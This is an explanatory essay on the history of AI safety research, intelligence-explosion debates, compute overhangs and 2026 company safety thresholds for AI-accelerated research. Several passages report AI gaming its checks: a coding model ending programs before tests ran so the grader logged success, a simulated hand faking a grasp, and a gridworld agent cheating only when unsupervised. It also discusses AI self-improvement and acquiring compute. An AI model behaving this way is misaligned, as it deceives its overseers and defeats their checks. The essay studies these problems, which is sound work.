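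However, it could have made the foundation spend faster. Cirstea, a commenter on an effective altruism forum, estimated from a quick look at its grants that Open Philanthropy had spent at most about $150 million on AI risk in the previous year. The foundation planned to roughly double its spending on global catastrophic risks over the next few years, which Cirstea thought far too cautious when many forecasters expected human-level AI within ten years. On these rough figures, even $300 million a year for a decade would be $3 billion, or 15% of the $20 billion the foundation had in 2022. It has other causes to fund, and money spent quickly on weak projects does little good. But while a funder that expects human-level AI in 30 years has good reason to spend slowly and build up the field, one that expects it in ten should be trying much harder to create the projects it lacks.

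## Safety research built on expected routes to advanced AI

What safety researchers should study depends more on how advanced AI will arrive than on when, because they have to guess what kind of system they will need to make safe. In the 2000s and 2010s, some expected advanced AI to come from a few deep insights about intelligence, some from agents that learn everything by trial and error, and some from much larger versions of existing methods.

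### The debate over insight

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued on a blog about whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind. They called this "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange.

Yudkowsky's case began with feedback. People improve technology using brains that stay much the same, whereas an AI could improve the thing doing the improving. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008) he compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. If y is the total return, t is time and m is a constant:

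without reinvestment: y = m × t

with reinvestment: dy/dt = m × y, so y = e^(m × t)

He thought self-improvement would either peter out or explode, because only a narrow range of conditions would produce growth at a speed people could follow. A reader objected that the growth rate, m, can take any value. The doubling time is ln 2 ÷ m, which is about ten years if m is 0.07 a year and about one day if m is 250 a year, and the equation gives no reason to expect one value over the other.

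Yudkowsky expected fast growth to come mostly from insight. He thought a poor method would gain little from more hardware, and he would not have feared Cyc even if it ran on a computer the size of the Moon. He expected the main jump to come when an AI understood AI theory well enough to rewrite the standard textbook.

Hanson answered with an example from the history of tools. In the 1960s the engineer Douglas Engelbart set out to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team had demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If any team was going to improve itself explosively, it should have been this one. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that tools need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users. He also admired Cyc. He found it plausible that AI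 systems learned slowly because they knew so little, and expected an AI that could use Cyc's hand-entered facts to arrive well before one that could use ordinary human writing.

Language models learned from ordinary writing and did not need Cyc's hand-coded knowledge. In a comment on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which scores the two men's predictions, a reader argues that on Hanson's view deep learning should not have worked at all. But Yudkowsky expected too little from hardware. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer and the Chinchilla law account for 88% of the efficiency gains in language models, which supports the view that progress comes from a few big insights rather than thousands of small ones. Most of that gain appeared only because developers also used vastly more compute. In 2008, one of Yudkowsky's readers came closer than either man by suggesting that the program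 itself would be small and the "mind" would be a huge number of learned connections. If so, an AI would gain little from rewriting its own code.

### What the returns on intelligence depend on

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, tried to make the argument more precise by asking how much further improvement each improvement buys. He illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron there led to an average of k = 1.0006 new ones. At that rate the number of neutrons doubles in

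ln 2 ÷ ln 1.0006 ≈ 1,155 generations

The reactor's output doubled every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons came out late, which raised the average time per generation to about a tenth of a second. If k had been 1.0006 without counting the late neutrons, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

The same return on self-improvement can therefore produce slow or sudden growth, depending on how long each round takes. An AI that designs better chips has to wait for factories to make them, but it can improve its own software, or buy or steal time on existing computers, without that wait. A sudden takeoff is much more plausible if progress comes from algorithms than from new hardware.

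Yudkowsky also wrote in a footnote that well-intentioned projects most need the smartest researchers if algorithms matter more than hardware, and computing resources if hardware matters more. He did not think anyone could use hardware trends to predict when AI would arrive. He argued that Moravec's calculation multiplied a predictable trend in chips by an unknown requirement, which made the result unpredictable.

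Eliezer Yudkowsky expected one project to pull far ahead, mainly because he expected large returns from AI self-improvement, but also because he thought AI designs were too different for projects to share improvements. Since then, nearly all leading developers have adopted the transformer, and the best Chinese open-weight models are only months behind the best public American ones. This looks closer to what Robin Hanson expected, but his main dispute with Yudkowsky was about what happens once AI systems improve themselves.

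### Agent foundations

MIRI concentrated on theory. In its 2014 research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein wrote that little was known about how future systems would work, so researchers should develop basic concepts that would help with any of them. They divided the work into building reliable agents, making the agents' errors correctable, and specifying what the agents should value.

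Logical uncertainty is a good example. Ordinary probability theory assumes a reasoner knows every consequence of its beliefs, so it can't represent a sensible guess about an unfinished calculation. Someone who hasn't computed the trillionth digit of π should give a 10% chance that it is 7, even though the answer is fixed.

In 2016 MIRI researchers published logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. It treats each statement as a contract that pays $1 if the statement is true. It sets the prices so that no trader using a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. The prices then behave like sensible probabilities. The method is far too slow to use, but before it nobody could describe a satisfactory one even in theory.

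MIRI thought people needed insight to make AI safe, but not to make it powerful, so it isn't quite fair to say that language models refuted this agenda because they came from scale. In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), Nate Soares, its executive director, wrote that people could reach human-level AI by trial and error without understanding it, much as evolution had produced humans. MIRI said it did not discriminate between types of AI software. It looked for problems that people could not solve "even if the challenge were far simpler", for instance with plenty of computing power and very simple goals. If nobody can describe a safe system under those conditions, a particular route to AI is unlikely to remove the difficulty.

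The agenda still depended on the route in two ways. First, the research would take time, and a route that required no new theory left less of it. Second, researchers needed a way to connect the theory to real systems. If engineers write an AI's decision procedure themselves, they can replace a bad one with a better one. But a language model's decision procedure is spread across billions of learned parameters, and engineers can't tell from a theorem about ideal reasoning which of them to change. In a related complaint, a reader of *MIRI's Approach* said the method reflected an older style of computer science and an "obsession with exact solutions".

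MIRI did respond to machine learning. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) set out a second agenda, on how to choose the right objective for a learning system and limit the damage if the objective is wrong. MIRI planned to spend about half its time on this agenda.

Some of the concepts have lasted better than the theorems. Researchers still study corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. They also still study a danger that Soares described in 2018, that training a system to pursue one target may produce a system that pursues another. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans invented birth control so they could have sex without having children.

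### Keeping the results private

In 2017 MIRI began a more ambitious project to find new foundations for optimisation that could replace gradient descent and be easier to understand and control. Gradient descent trains neural networks by making small adjustments to their parameters. In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most of its new research private by default.

Soares gave several reasons. Writing for outsiders took time, and early ideas were too confused to help them. Researchers thought more freely in closed meetings, because in public they tended to avoid ideas that might turn out to be dangerous. They worried that a theory of safe AI might also help people build unsafe AI. Soares compared interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors and doesn't make computers any faster, with probability theory, which can't recognise a cat by itself but helped researchers invent the systems that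 can. Publishing something like interval arithmetic would be harmless, but MIRI could not tell in advance which kind of knowledge its own results would be.

This policy makes the most sense if ideas drive progress. Soares acknowledged that the danger would be smaller if existing deep learning was already close to human-level AI, because new theory would then have little time to make a difference. The general worry was reasonable, since Google researchers had published the transformer as a better way to translate text, years before its largest benefits appeared. But the transformer's inventors were trying to improve performance, and MIRI's best-known public results have had no comparable effect.

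Soares expected secrecy to make it harder to hire researchers, get feedback from outsiders and raise money. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), he reported that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. They had also moved too slowly, given how soon they thought advanced AI might come.

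The work's secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell those explanations apart. Outside criticism might have exposed a flaw in the theory sooner, but it would have helped less if the problem was too hard. The sums involved were modest. In 2020, MIRI spent a little over $7.4 million on all its work and received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy.

After several years of looking for alternatives, MIRI made policy and public communication its priority. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that MIRI had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and relatively more hopeful about international agreements to halt frontier AI development. MIRI concluded that its theory would probably not be ready in time. It still supported some technical research, so language models had not persuaded it that the theory was unnecessary.

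### Agents trained from scratch

Many researchers in the mid-2010s expected advanced AI to come from reinforcement learning. DeepMind's programs had learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen, and in March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. These successes made it natural to imagine a future AI as an agent that starts with almost no knowledge and learns whatever behaviour earns reward.

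"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues published that June, turned this picture into a list of research problems. Their main example was a cleaning robot:

- It might knock over a vase because going around takes longer.
- If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might cover the mess up or switch off its camera.
- Its owner can't check every decision, such as whether it threw away a sweet wrapper or a phone.
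- It might learn about electrical sockets by putting a wet mop in one.
- Habits it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory.

"AI Safety Gridworlds", a 2017 paper by DeepMind researchers, introduced small tests for problems like these. In each test, an agent moves around a grid and receives a visible reward, while a hidden score measures the behaviour the researchers want. In one test, the agent loses points for taking a shortcut, but only when a supervisor is present, so it can earn the most reward by taking the unwanted shortcut only when the supervisor is absent. On tests where the reward and the hidden score conflicted, two standard learning algorithms learned to get high rewards but did poorly on the hidden score. This is hardly surprising, since the algorithms had no information about that score, but the tests gave researchers an easy way to compare proposed solutions.

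AlphaGo Zero, released in October 2017, seemed to confirm the expected route to advanced AI. It learned Go without studying any human games, and after three days of training it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his side of the 2008 debate, because a simple design had played better without centuries of human Go knowledge. Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple tools that did narrow tasks better than people, and this was one more. Go was an unusually favourable case because its rules are exact, the winner is obvious, and a computer can play millions of games against itself, whereas running a company or being a good friend offered no similar conditions.

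Language models reversed the order of learning, because they are trained on an enormous amount of human writing before they get any reward. A robot controlled by one would already have learned that people care about vases and that wet mops are dangerous near electrical sockets. Dangerous exploration and ignorance of ordinary preferences therefore became less pressing, though they remain problems for robots. Checking an AI's work became a more urgent problem because language models soon produced more code and text than people could review.

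The early work was also useful because it suggested that if nobody can write down a good reward, a system might learn one from people. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) turned this idea into a research programme aimed at creating "agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions".

### Scaling known methods

In "Prosaic AI Alignment" (2016), Paul Christiano asked what would happen if people built human-level AI without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He gave this scenario a better than 10% chance and argued that it should be the largest focus of safety research.

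Even a low probability that familiar methods would lead to advanced AI was enough to justify the work, because the work would be worth more in that case. Christiano guessed that an hour of research was about ten times as important if advanced AI came within 15 years, and familiar methods were the most likely way for it to come that soon. If familiar methods have a 10% chance of succeeding, and would do so within 15 years, that case has a weight of 0.1 × 10 = 1, against 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for everything else. Researchers could also start immediately, since they already had the kind of system they were worried about. MIRI thought that making such systems safe was probably infeasible. Christiano replied that it is very hard to be sure a problem has no solution, and that a convincing demonstration of infeasibility would still be valuable because it would show that the world had to rely on coordination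 instead. In 2024, MIRI largely came to the view that the world had to rely on coordination, although without such a demonstration.

In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to learn a reward from human preferences. A person watches two short clips of an agent and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each clip a score R that predicts the choice:

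probability of preferring clip A = e^(R_A) ÷ (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B))

If clip A scores one point higher than clip B, the model predicts that the person will pick A 73% of the time. The agent then trains on these scores. With about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which is hard to describe in a reward formula. But the method can also reward an agent for merely looking successful. One simulated hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to be holding it.

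The experiments used games and simulated robots, but the method proved most important for language models. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. ChatGPT used the same approach. Christiano was right that familiar methods might be enough, but he had expected powerful AI to come mainly from reinforcement learning and did not foresee the importance of pretraining. His research agenda remained useful because reward models can score both text and the movements of simulated robots.

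Learning from preferences was published as a safety method, but it also increased what AI could do, which was the side effect MIRI had feared from its own work. It made language models much more useful, which helped turn them into a huge business and attracted more investment. Companies would probably have found some other way to make the models follow instructions.

The writer Gwern Branwen made the fullest early case for scale in "The Scaling Hypothesis", written soon after GPT-3 appeared in May 2020. A text predictor first learns which letters and words are common, then grammar, then facts. To reduce its remaining errors, it has to learn harder things, such as how an argument or a story is likely to continue. If a large enough network keeps reducing its errors, it should acquire something like reasoning without anyone designing it. Gwern thought OpenAI was almost alone in betting on this,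 while DeepMind expected to need to invent many separate components and then enlarge them. Gwern's general prediction has held up very well, although developers had to correct how they divided compute between model size and data, and many recent gains have come from reinforcement learning.

### Reward-seeking returns

As reinforcement learning became a larger part of language model training, old worries about it returned. Safety researchers had long disagreed about how it affects a system's aims. Training selects behaviour that gets reward, but a system can get reward without wanting it, just as a student can earn good marks out of interest in the subject.

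"Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation" (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that OpenAI was training on programming tasks. The model learned to end a program before the tests could run, so the grader recorded a success whether or not the code worked. This doesn't settle whether the model wanted the reward. One way to find out is to teach a model that its grader rewards one behavior and its users want another, and see which it chooses. If versions from later in training choose the rewarded behavior more often, reinforcement learning is probably teaching them to please whoever scores them.

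Training on a wider variety of tasks could strengthen a model's habit of working out what the grader wants and supplying it, because variety favours strategies that work on every task. If a model trains equally on 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind gets reinforced in 1% of the training, while this habit can get reinforced throughout. Developers usually add variety to make models more capable, so if this argument is right, doing so could also make them more inclined to please the grader.

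Researchers in 2016 and 2017 identified a real problem, but they imagined it in simpler learners than today's language models. A gridworld agent encountered its supervisor only as a feature of the grid that affected its reward. A language model is trained on text about exams, inspectors and cheating before it receives its first reward, and it can reason about what a grader probably checks.

### The compute overhang

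A compute overhang is a stock of hardware that is more powerful than current methods can exploit. The larger the overhang, the more abrupt the effect of a better method, because developers can immediately run that method at full scale. Yudkowsky made an early version of this argument in *Hard Takeoff*. He wrote that processors ran at 2 billion cycles a second, while neurons fire about 100 times a second, but nobody knew how to use that speed for thinking. Discovering how could cause a sudden jump in AI capability.

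In 2023 the argument became a reason not to pause AI development. In February, OpenAI wrote that advanced AI might arrive more gradually if it came soon, because there would be less of an overhang. A month later, an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Critics replied that chips and methods would keep improving during the pause, so the first models trained afterward would be a dangerous leap.

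How big a leap depends on the length of the pause and on what else stops. Epoch AI's figures imply that effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year:

| Pause | What continues | Jump in effective compute afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | everything except large training runs | 10.7^0.5 ≈ 3× |
| 2 years | everything except large training runs | 10.7² ≈ 114× |
| 2 years | chips double in performance every two years, and methods improve 1.6-fold a year | 2 × 1.6² ≈ 5× |

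Training compute alone grew about 60-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so a six-month pause could not have produced an unusual leap. A two-year pause could have, but only if companies had kept buying chips and improving methods as fast as before. They would have had less reason to buy chips they could not use for large training runs, although they would still have needed many to serve customers. They would also have learned less about methods whose benefits appear only at scale.

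Even if developers caught up fully after a pause, they would only be where they would have been without it, and safety researchers would have had the extra time. A government could also raise the limit on the size of training runs in steps instead of lifting it all at once. And OpenAI did not behave as if it feared an overhang. In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, was seeking trillions of dollars to expand global chip production.

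The assumptions behind the argument also changed. In 2008, Yudkowsky described a world with plenty of hardware and no good theory. By 2023, the leading developers had a method that worked and wanted more chips than they could get, so there was little idle hardware that someone with a new idea could exploit.

One kind of overhang does remain. Running a model takes about a third as much compute per token as training it, so the chips that trained a model can process three times as many tokens in the same time. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens in three months, that is

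3 × (15 × 10¹²) ÷ (7.8 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 5.8 million tokens per second

or about 115,000 copies writing 50 tokens a second each. The real number would be lower, because chips spend much of their time waiting for memory when a model writes. Still, the first AI able to do a researcher's job could have thousands of copies at work almost immediately, with or without a pause.

Yudkowsky himself drew the opposite conclusion from people who used the argument against a pause. In a March 2023 essay for *Time*, he called for a limit on the compute anyone could use for training, which governments would lower as methods improved. The overhang matters most for a long halt of the kind MIRI wants. Over 20 years, chips that double in performance every two years become about 1,000 times better, and methods that improve 1.6-fold a year become about 12,000 times more efficient. These rates might not last that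 long, especially during a halt. But an agreement that stopped only large training runs would become harder to enforce every year, so a long halt would probably also have to restrict chip production, and perhaps the publication of new methods.

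## Company safety rules that depend on why progress speeds up

AI companies also write safety rules for themselves, and the first ones relied on effective compute. The companies worried that a dangerous ability might appear between tests, so they promised to test at regular intervals of progress. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 called for tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of the same year called for them after every doubling. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of 2024 set the interval at sixfold. At Epoch AI's estimate of 10.7-fold growth a year, that meant testing about every 7 months at Anthropic, every 3½ months at OpenAI and every 9 months at Google DeepMind.

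This was a better trigger than raw training compute because a company that doubled its efficiency had to test as soon as one that doubled its computing power, and nobody had to decide which had improved the model.

### Why the early triggers were hard to apply

In pretraining, a company can estimate a new model's effective compute by comparing its loss with the scaling law for older methods. This comparison doesn't work for reasoning models, because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers and doesn't necessarily make a model better at predicting text.

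The reinforcement learning used for DeepSeek's R1, for example, hardly changed its total training compute. The improvement also has no single equivalent in effective compute, because a model without reasoning training might need hundreds of times more compute to match R1 at competition mathematics but hardly any more to match it at recalling facts. Inference compute is even harder to count, since letting a finished model work ten times longer on a problem doesn't change its training.

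Anthropic and Google DeepMind had partly expected this and also promised tests after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Later versions relied less on compute. In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger but added a second one for six months' worth of accumulated improvements after pretraining. In 2025 OpenAI replaced its twofold rule with a promise to test every frontier model it planned to release, and Google DeepMind replaced its sixfold rule with a promise to test its most powerful models regularly. Companies can follow these rules without solving the measurement problem, but they are less specific about how much a model may improve before the next test. The policies also keep changing. Anthropic (2026) lists three new versions of its own policy between late April and early July.

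### The claim that pretraining had run out

Reasoning models arrived just as many people decided that pretraining was finished. In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI that year, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. A month later he told a conference that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". He said the limit was data, because computing power was still growing but there was only one internet.

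OpenAI published evidence on this two years later. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare their models by log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

OpenAI tested its models on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of their training. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score zero. The scores below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the last column converts them into probabilities, assuming natural logarithms.

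| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), they fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. Getting from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the first rate and would take one year at the second.

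Sutskever was right about what had been happening, at least at OpenAI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training and from reasoning. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model, which scored about as well as GPT-5.5 did in 2026. That suggests pretraining still improved with scale and that OpenAI mostly chose to use its compute elsewhere. Sutskever's claim failed as a forecast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the figures as rare confirmation from a closed laboratory.

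The sevenfold figure is high partly because the slow period includes the long flat stretch. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the loss fell by 0.08 in about a year or less. The 2026 rate is at most about twice as fast as that, so part of the acceleration is a return to an earlier pace.

### What the loss can show about the cause

Log-perplexity does not reveal why a model improved. A developer can lower it with a larger training run, a better design or better data. Under the Chinchilla law, with the corrected constants, the part of the loss that training can remove shrinks in proportion to effective compute raised to the power −0.18. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of the loss on its code is unavoidable, and the answer changes the result enormously. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 takes

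- 2.7 times more effective compute if none of the loss is unavoidable
- 13 times more if 0.5 of it is
- 40 times more if 0.6 of it is

These constants come from ordinary text, so the figures for code could differ. But the formula implies that steady growth in effective compute produces ever smaller yearly falls. If the faster fall is real, effective compute in pretraining must have started growing faster.

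The flat stretch may not be entirely real. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts Ord's explanation but notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens were 10% longer, an equally good model's loss per token would rise by about 10%, from 0.91 to 1.00. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the flat stretch hides some progress. Newer models may also have trained on more code like OpenAI's, which would lower their loss without improving their general ability as much.

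To find out why progress speeds up, OpenAI would have to publish the training compute for each model. Ideally, it would also train old designs on new data and new designs on old data, as Patel and Han did at small scale.

As with effective compute, a company can use log-perplexity to trigger safety tests without having to explain why its models improved. It also has the same weakness, because a rule based on it would have triggered few if any tests between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when reasoning models transformed what AI could do.

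### Rules about AI speeding up AI research

Other rules do require an attribution. Companies expect AI systems to take over more and more of AI research, which could make progress too fast for safety work to keep up. Anthropic's policy therefore has a threshold for it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the current version sets two conditions:

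- Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
- The speed-up is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

Anthropic's explanation for its faster progress changed during 2026. When it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, it described the model's gains as "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance", as quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. It had interviewed the researchers involved but said it could not publish the details. In a public report in August, it said AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.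 METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators.

METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's February report in May. It thought a staff survey central to the report's argument was too small and too vague to show much about the risk.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR then sent a small team into the company for eleven weeks, from August to October. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR's public estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers'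 models lowered the figure to 1.4. These details come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably mattered in late 2025. If that guess is right, AI's contribution alone would have raised the pace to

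1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7 times the earlier rate

For AI alone to double the pace, the total would have to reach 2.25. Anthropic's second condition requires only that AI be a plausible cause, so a lower total could meet the threshold.

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress. The reason is legitimate, but the redactions remove the evidence that would separate AI's contribution from everything else.

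The blogger Nostalgebraist has proposed a different cause: Anthropic may have benefited from reasoning training a year later than OpenAI did. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a comment thread that is still running, he notes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale reasoning training. Nobody credited that change to AI systems doing research, because the coding agents of the time were too weak. Anthropic's models show one similar change, in late 2025.

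METR's finding about training compute does not rule this out, because a company can move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning without making the total grow faster. Epoch AI also found the causes of the 2024 acceleration hard to separate, since reasoning, heavier reinforcement learning and more inference compute all arrived within a few months. One of its four measures, a test that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Recent training had not focused on this kind of test.

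The internal models METR included make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, with no lasting change of pace, though one could argue this from Anthropic's public models alone (Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). A reader who redrew METR's graph found that a jump followed by progress 1.63 times as fast fit the data well (dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*). That would still be an acceleration, but below Anthropic's threshold.

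Test scores may also not reflect real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that forecasts based on such scores put the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time at 33 times what OpenAI measured on its own internal work and 41 times what Google measured. METR itself limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks.

### How Anthropic met its threshold

On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It said it had judged this from its general pace of progress and from "what we expect from future models", and not from the behaviour of its current ones. A day earlier it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single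 model and the other is about where the research is heading.

A warning is of little use after the event, so it makes sense to base it on expectations. But this makes the attribution even harder to check, because Anthropic has to predict both how fast its future models will improve and how much of that improvement AI will cause.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in October 2026, according to Decrypt, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company credited the unusually good scores of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and more investment in its organisation. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called AI's help in building successor models a major factor in recent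 gains.

The two accounts may be compatible. As easy ideas run out, researchers need more effort to keep the same pace, so AI could contribute a great deal without progress speeding up. The company might also have changed its mind as newer models came out. An index that a company tracks over time is better evidence than a remark in an interview, but neither shows what would have happened without AI.

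### Why the cause affects how far the speed-up can go

Cotra, who wrote Bio Anchors and now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, has calculated how much help AI must be giving if it really has doubled the pace. On a log scale, growth in effective compute is the sum of growth in training compute and growth in efficiency. With Epoch AI's figures of 3.6-fold and threefold a year, that is

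log 3.6 + log 3 = 0.56 + 0.48 = 1.03

Doubling this to 2.07 without faster growth in compute means raising the second term from 0.48 to 1.51, so methods have to improve about three times as fast. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so a threefold increase takes about nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates four to nine times, or perhaps ten after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain, which is consistent with this, though people are poor judges of how much AI helps them.

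Whether such help can keep increasing depends on a feedback loop. In Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, better methods make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds further methods. Let s be the percentage by which the discovery of new methods speeds up when existing methods become 1% better, with compute and human labour held fixed. If methods become ten times better, their yearly growth rate is multiplied by 10^(s − 1). That gives

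s = 0.8: 10^(−0.2) ≈ 0.6, so progress slows down

s = 1.2: 10^(0.2) ≈ 1.6, so progress speeds up by itself

They roughly calculated that the loop would sustain itself only if one more point on the Epoch index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimated the actual gain at about 9%, though it was rising. Their paper came out in September, before METR's assessment, but a doubled pace of progress would not contradict the paper, because progress can speed up while a company keeps adding chips and staff and still slow down if the company stops adding them.

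Scale-dependent methods make the loop more likely to run short of compute. A company that relies on AI researchers without larger training runs will miss the extra gain these methods bring at scale. Its AI researchers would also need large experiments to discover such methods. If the rate of discovery depends on labour to the power 0.2 instead of the square root, a hundred times more research labour speeds up discovery only 2.5 times, compared with ten times in Cotra's calculation.

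Ho, writing for Epoch AI, thinks the net effect is unclear. His best guess is that better methods and data together cut the compute requirement tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Many models of the feedback loop use a threefold cut. If the same research effort produced tenfold gains, its returns were about twice as high as in those models (log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1), which makes a self-sustaining loop more likely. AI researchers might also find ways around the need for scale. If most of the gain comes from better data, the loop could run further without larger training runs, because AI can write and check examples, though this also takes compute.

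*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis too.

### Crediting the wrong cause

Suppose that a company's effective compute normally grows 10.7-fold a year and that its pace has just doubled, so that it grew by 10.7², or 114-fold, in the past year. What happens in the second year depends on the cause:

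| Cause of the doubling | Growth in the second year | Growth over both years |
|---|---|---|
| a new kind of training whose extra gains are used up after a year | 10.7× | 1,200× |
| AI help that is just enough to sustain the new pace | 114× | 13,000× |
| AI help that doubles the pace again | 13,000× | 1.5 million× |

A company that credits new training methods when AI is the real cause will expect the situation in the first row but may face the one in the third. It will allow too little time for testing and security, and its own threshold will not trigger a warning. Something like this may already have happened on a small scale. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold, almost four months before the company announced the crossing. At twice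 the usual pace, a company makes eight months of progress in four. METR agreed that those models posed little risk of catastrophe, so the delay probably did no serious harm, but the same delay would matter more with stronger models.

A company can also make the opposite mistake and see a feedback loop where there is none. If Anthropic's speed-up came mainly from reasoning training, it may slow down without any intervention. A company that slowed its work for fear of a feedback loop would then fall behind rivals that might be less careful, and people would take its next warning less seriously. It might also choose the wrong remedy, since limiting the use of AI in research does little if the gains come from compute or data.

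The cause of the speed-up also matters for Anthropic's latest decision. On 30 November, the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Pausing releases protects the public from misuse of those models. But if AI is driving the speed-up, it does so inside the company, and research can continue at the same pace unless Anthropic also limits its own use of unreleased models.

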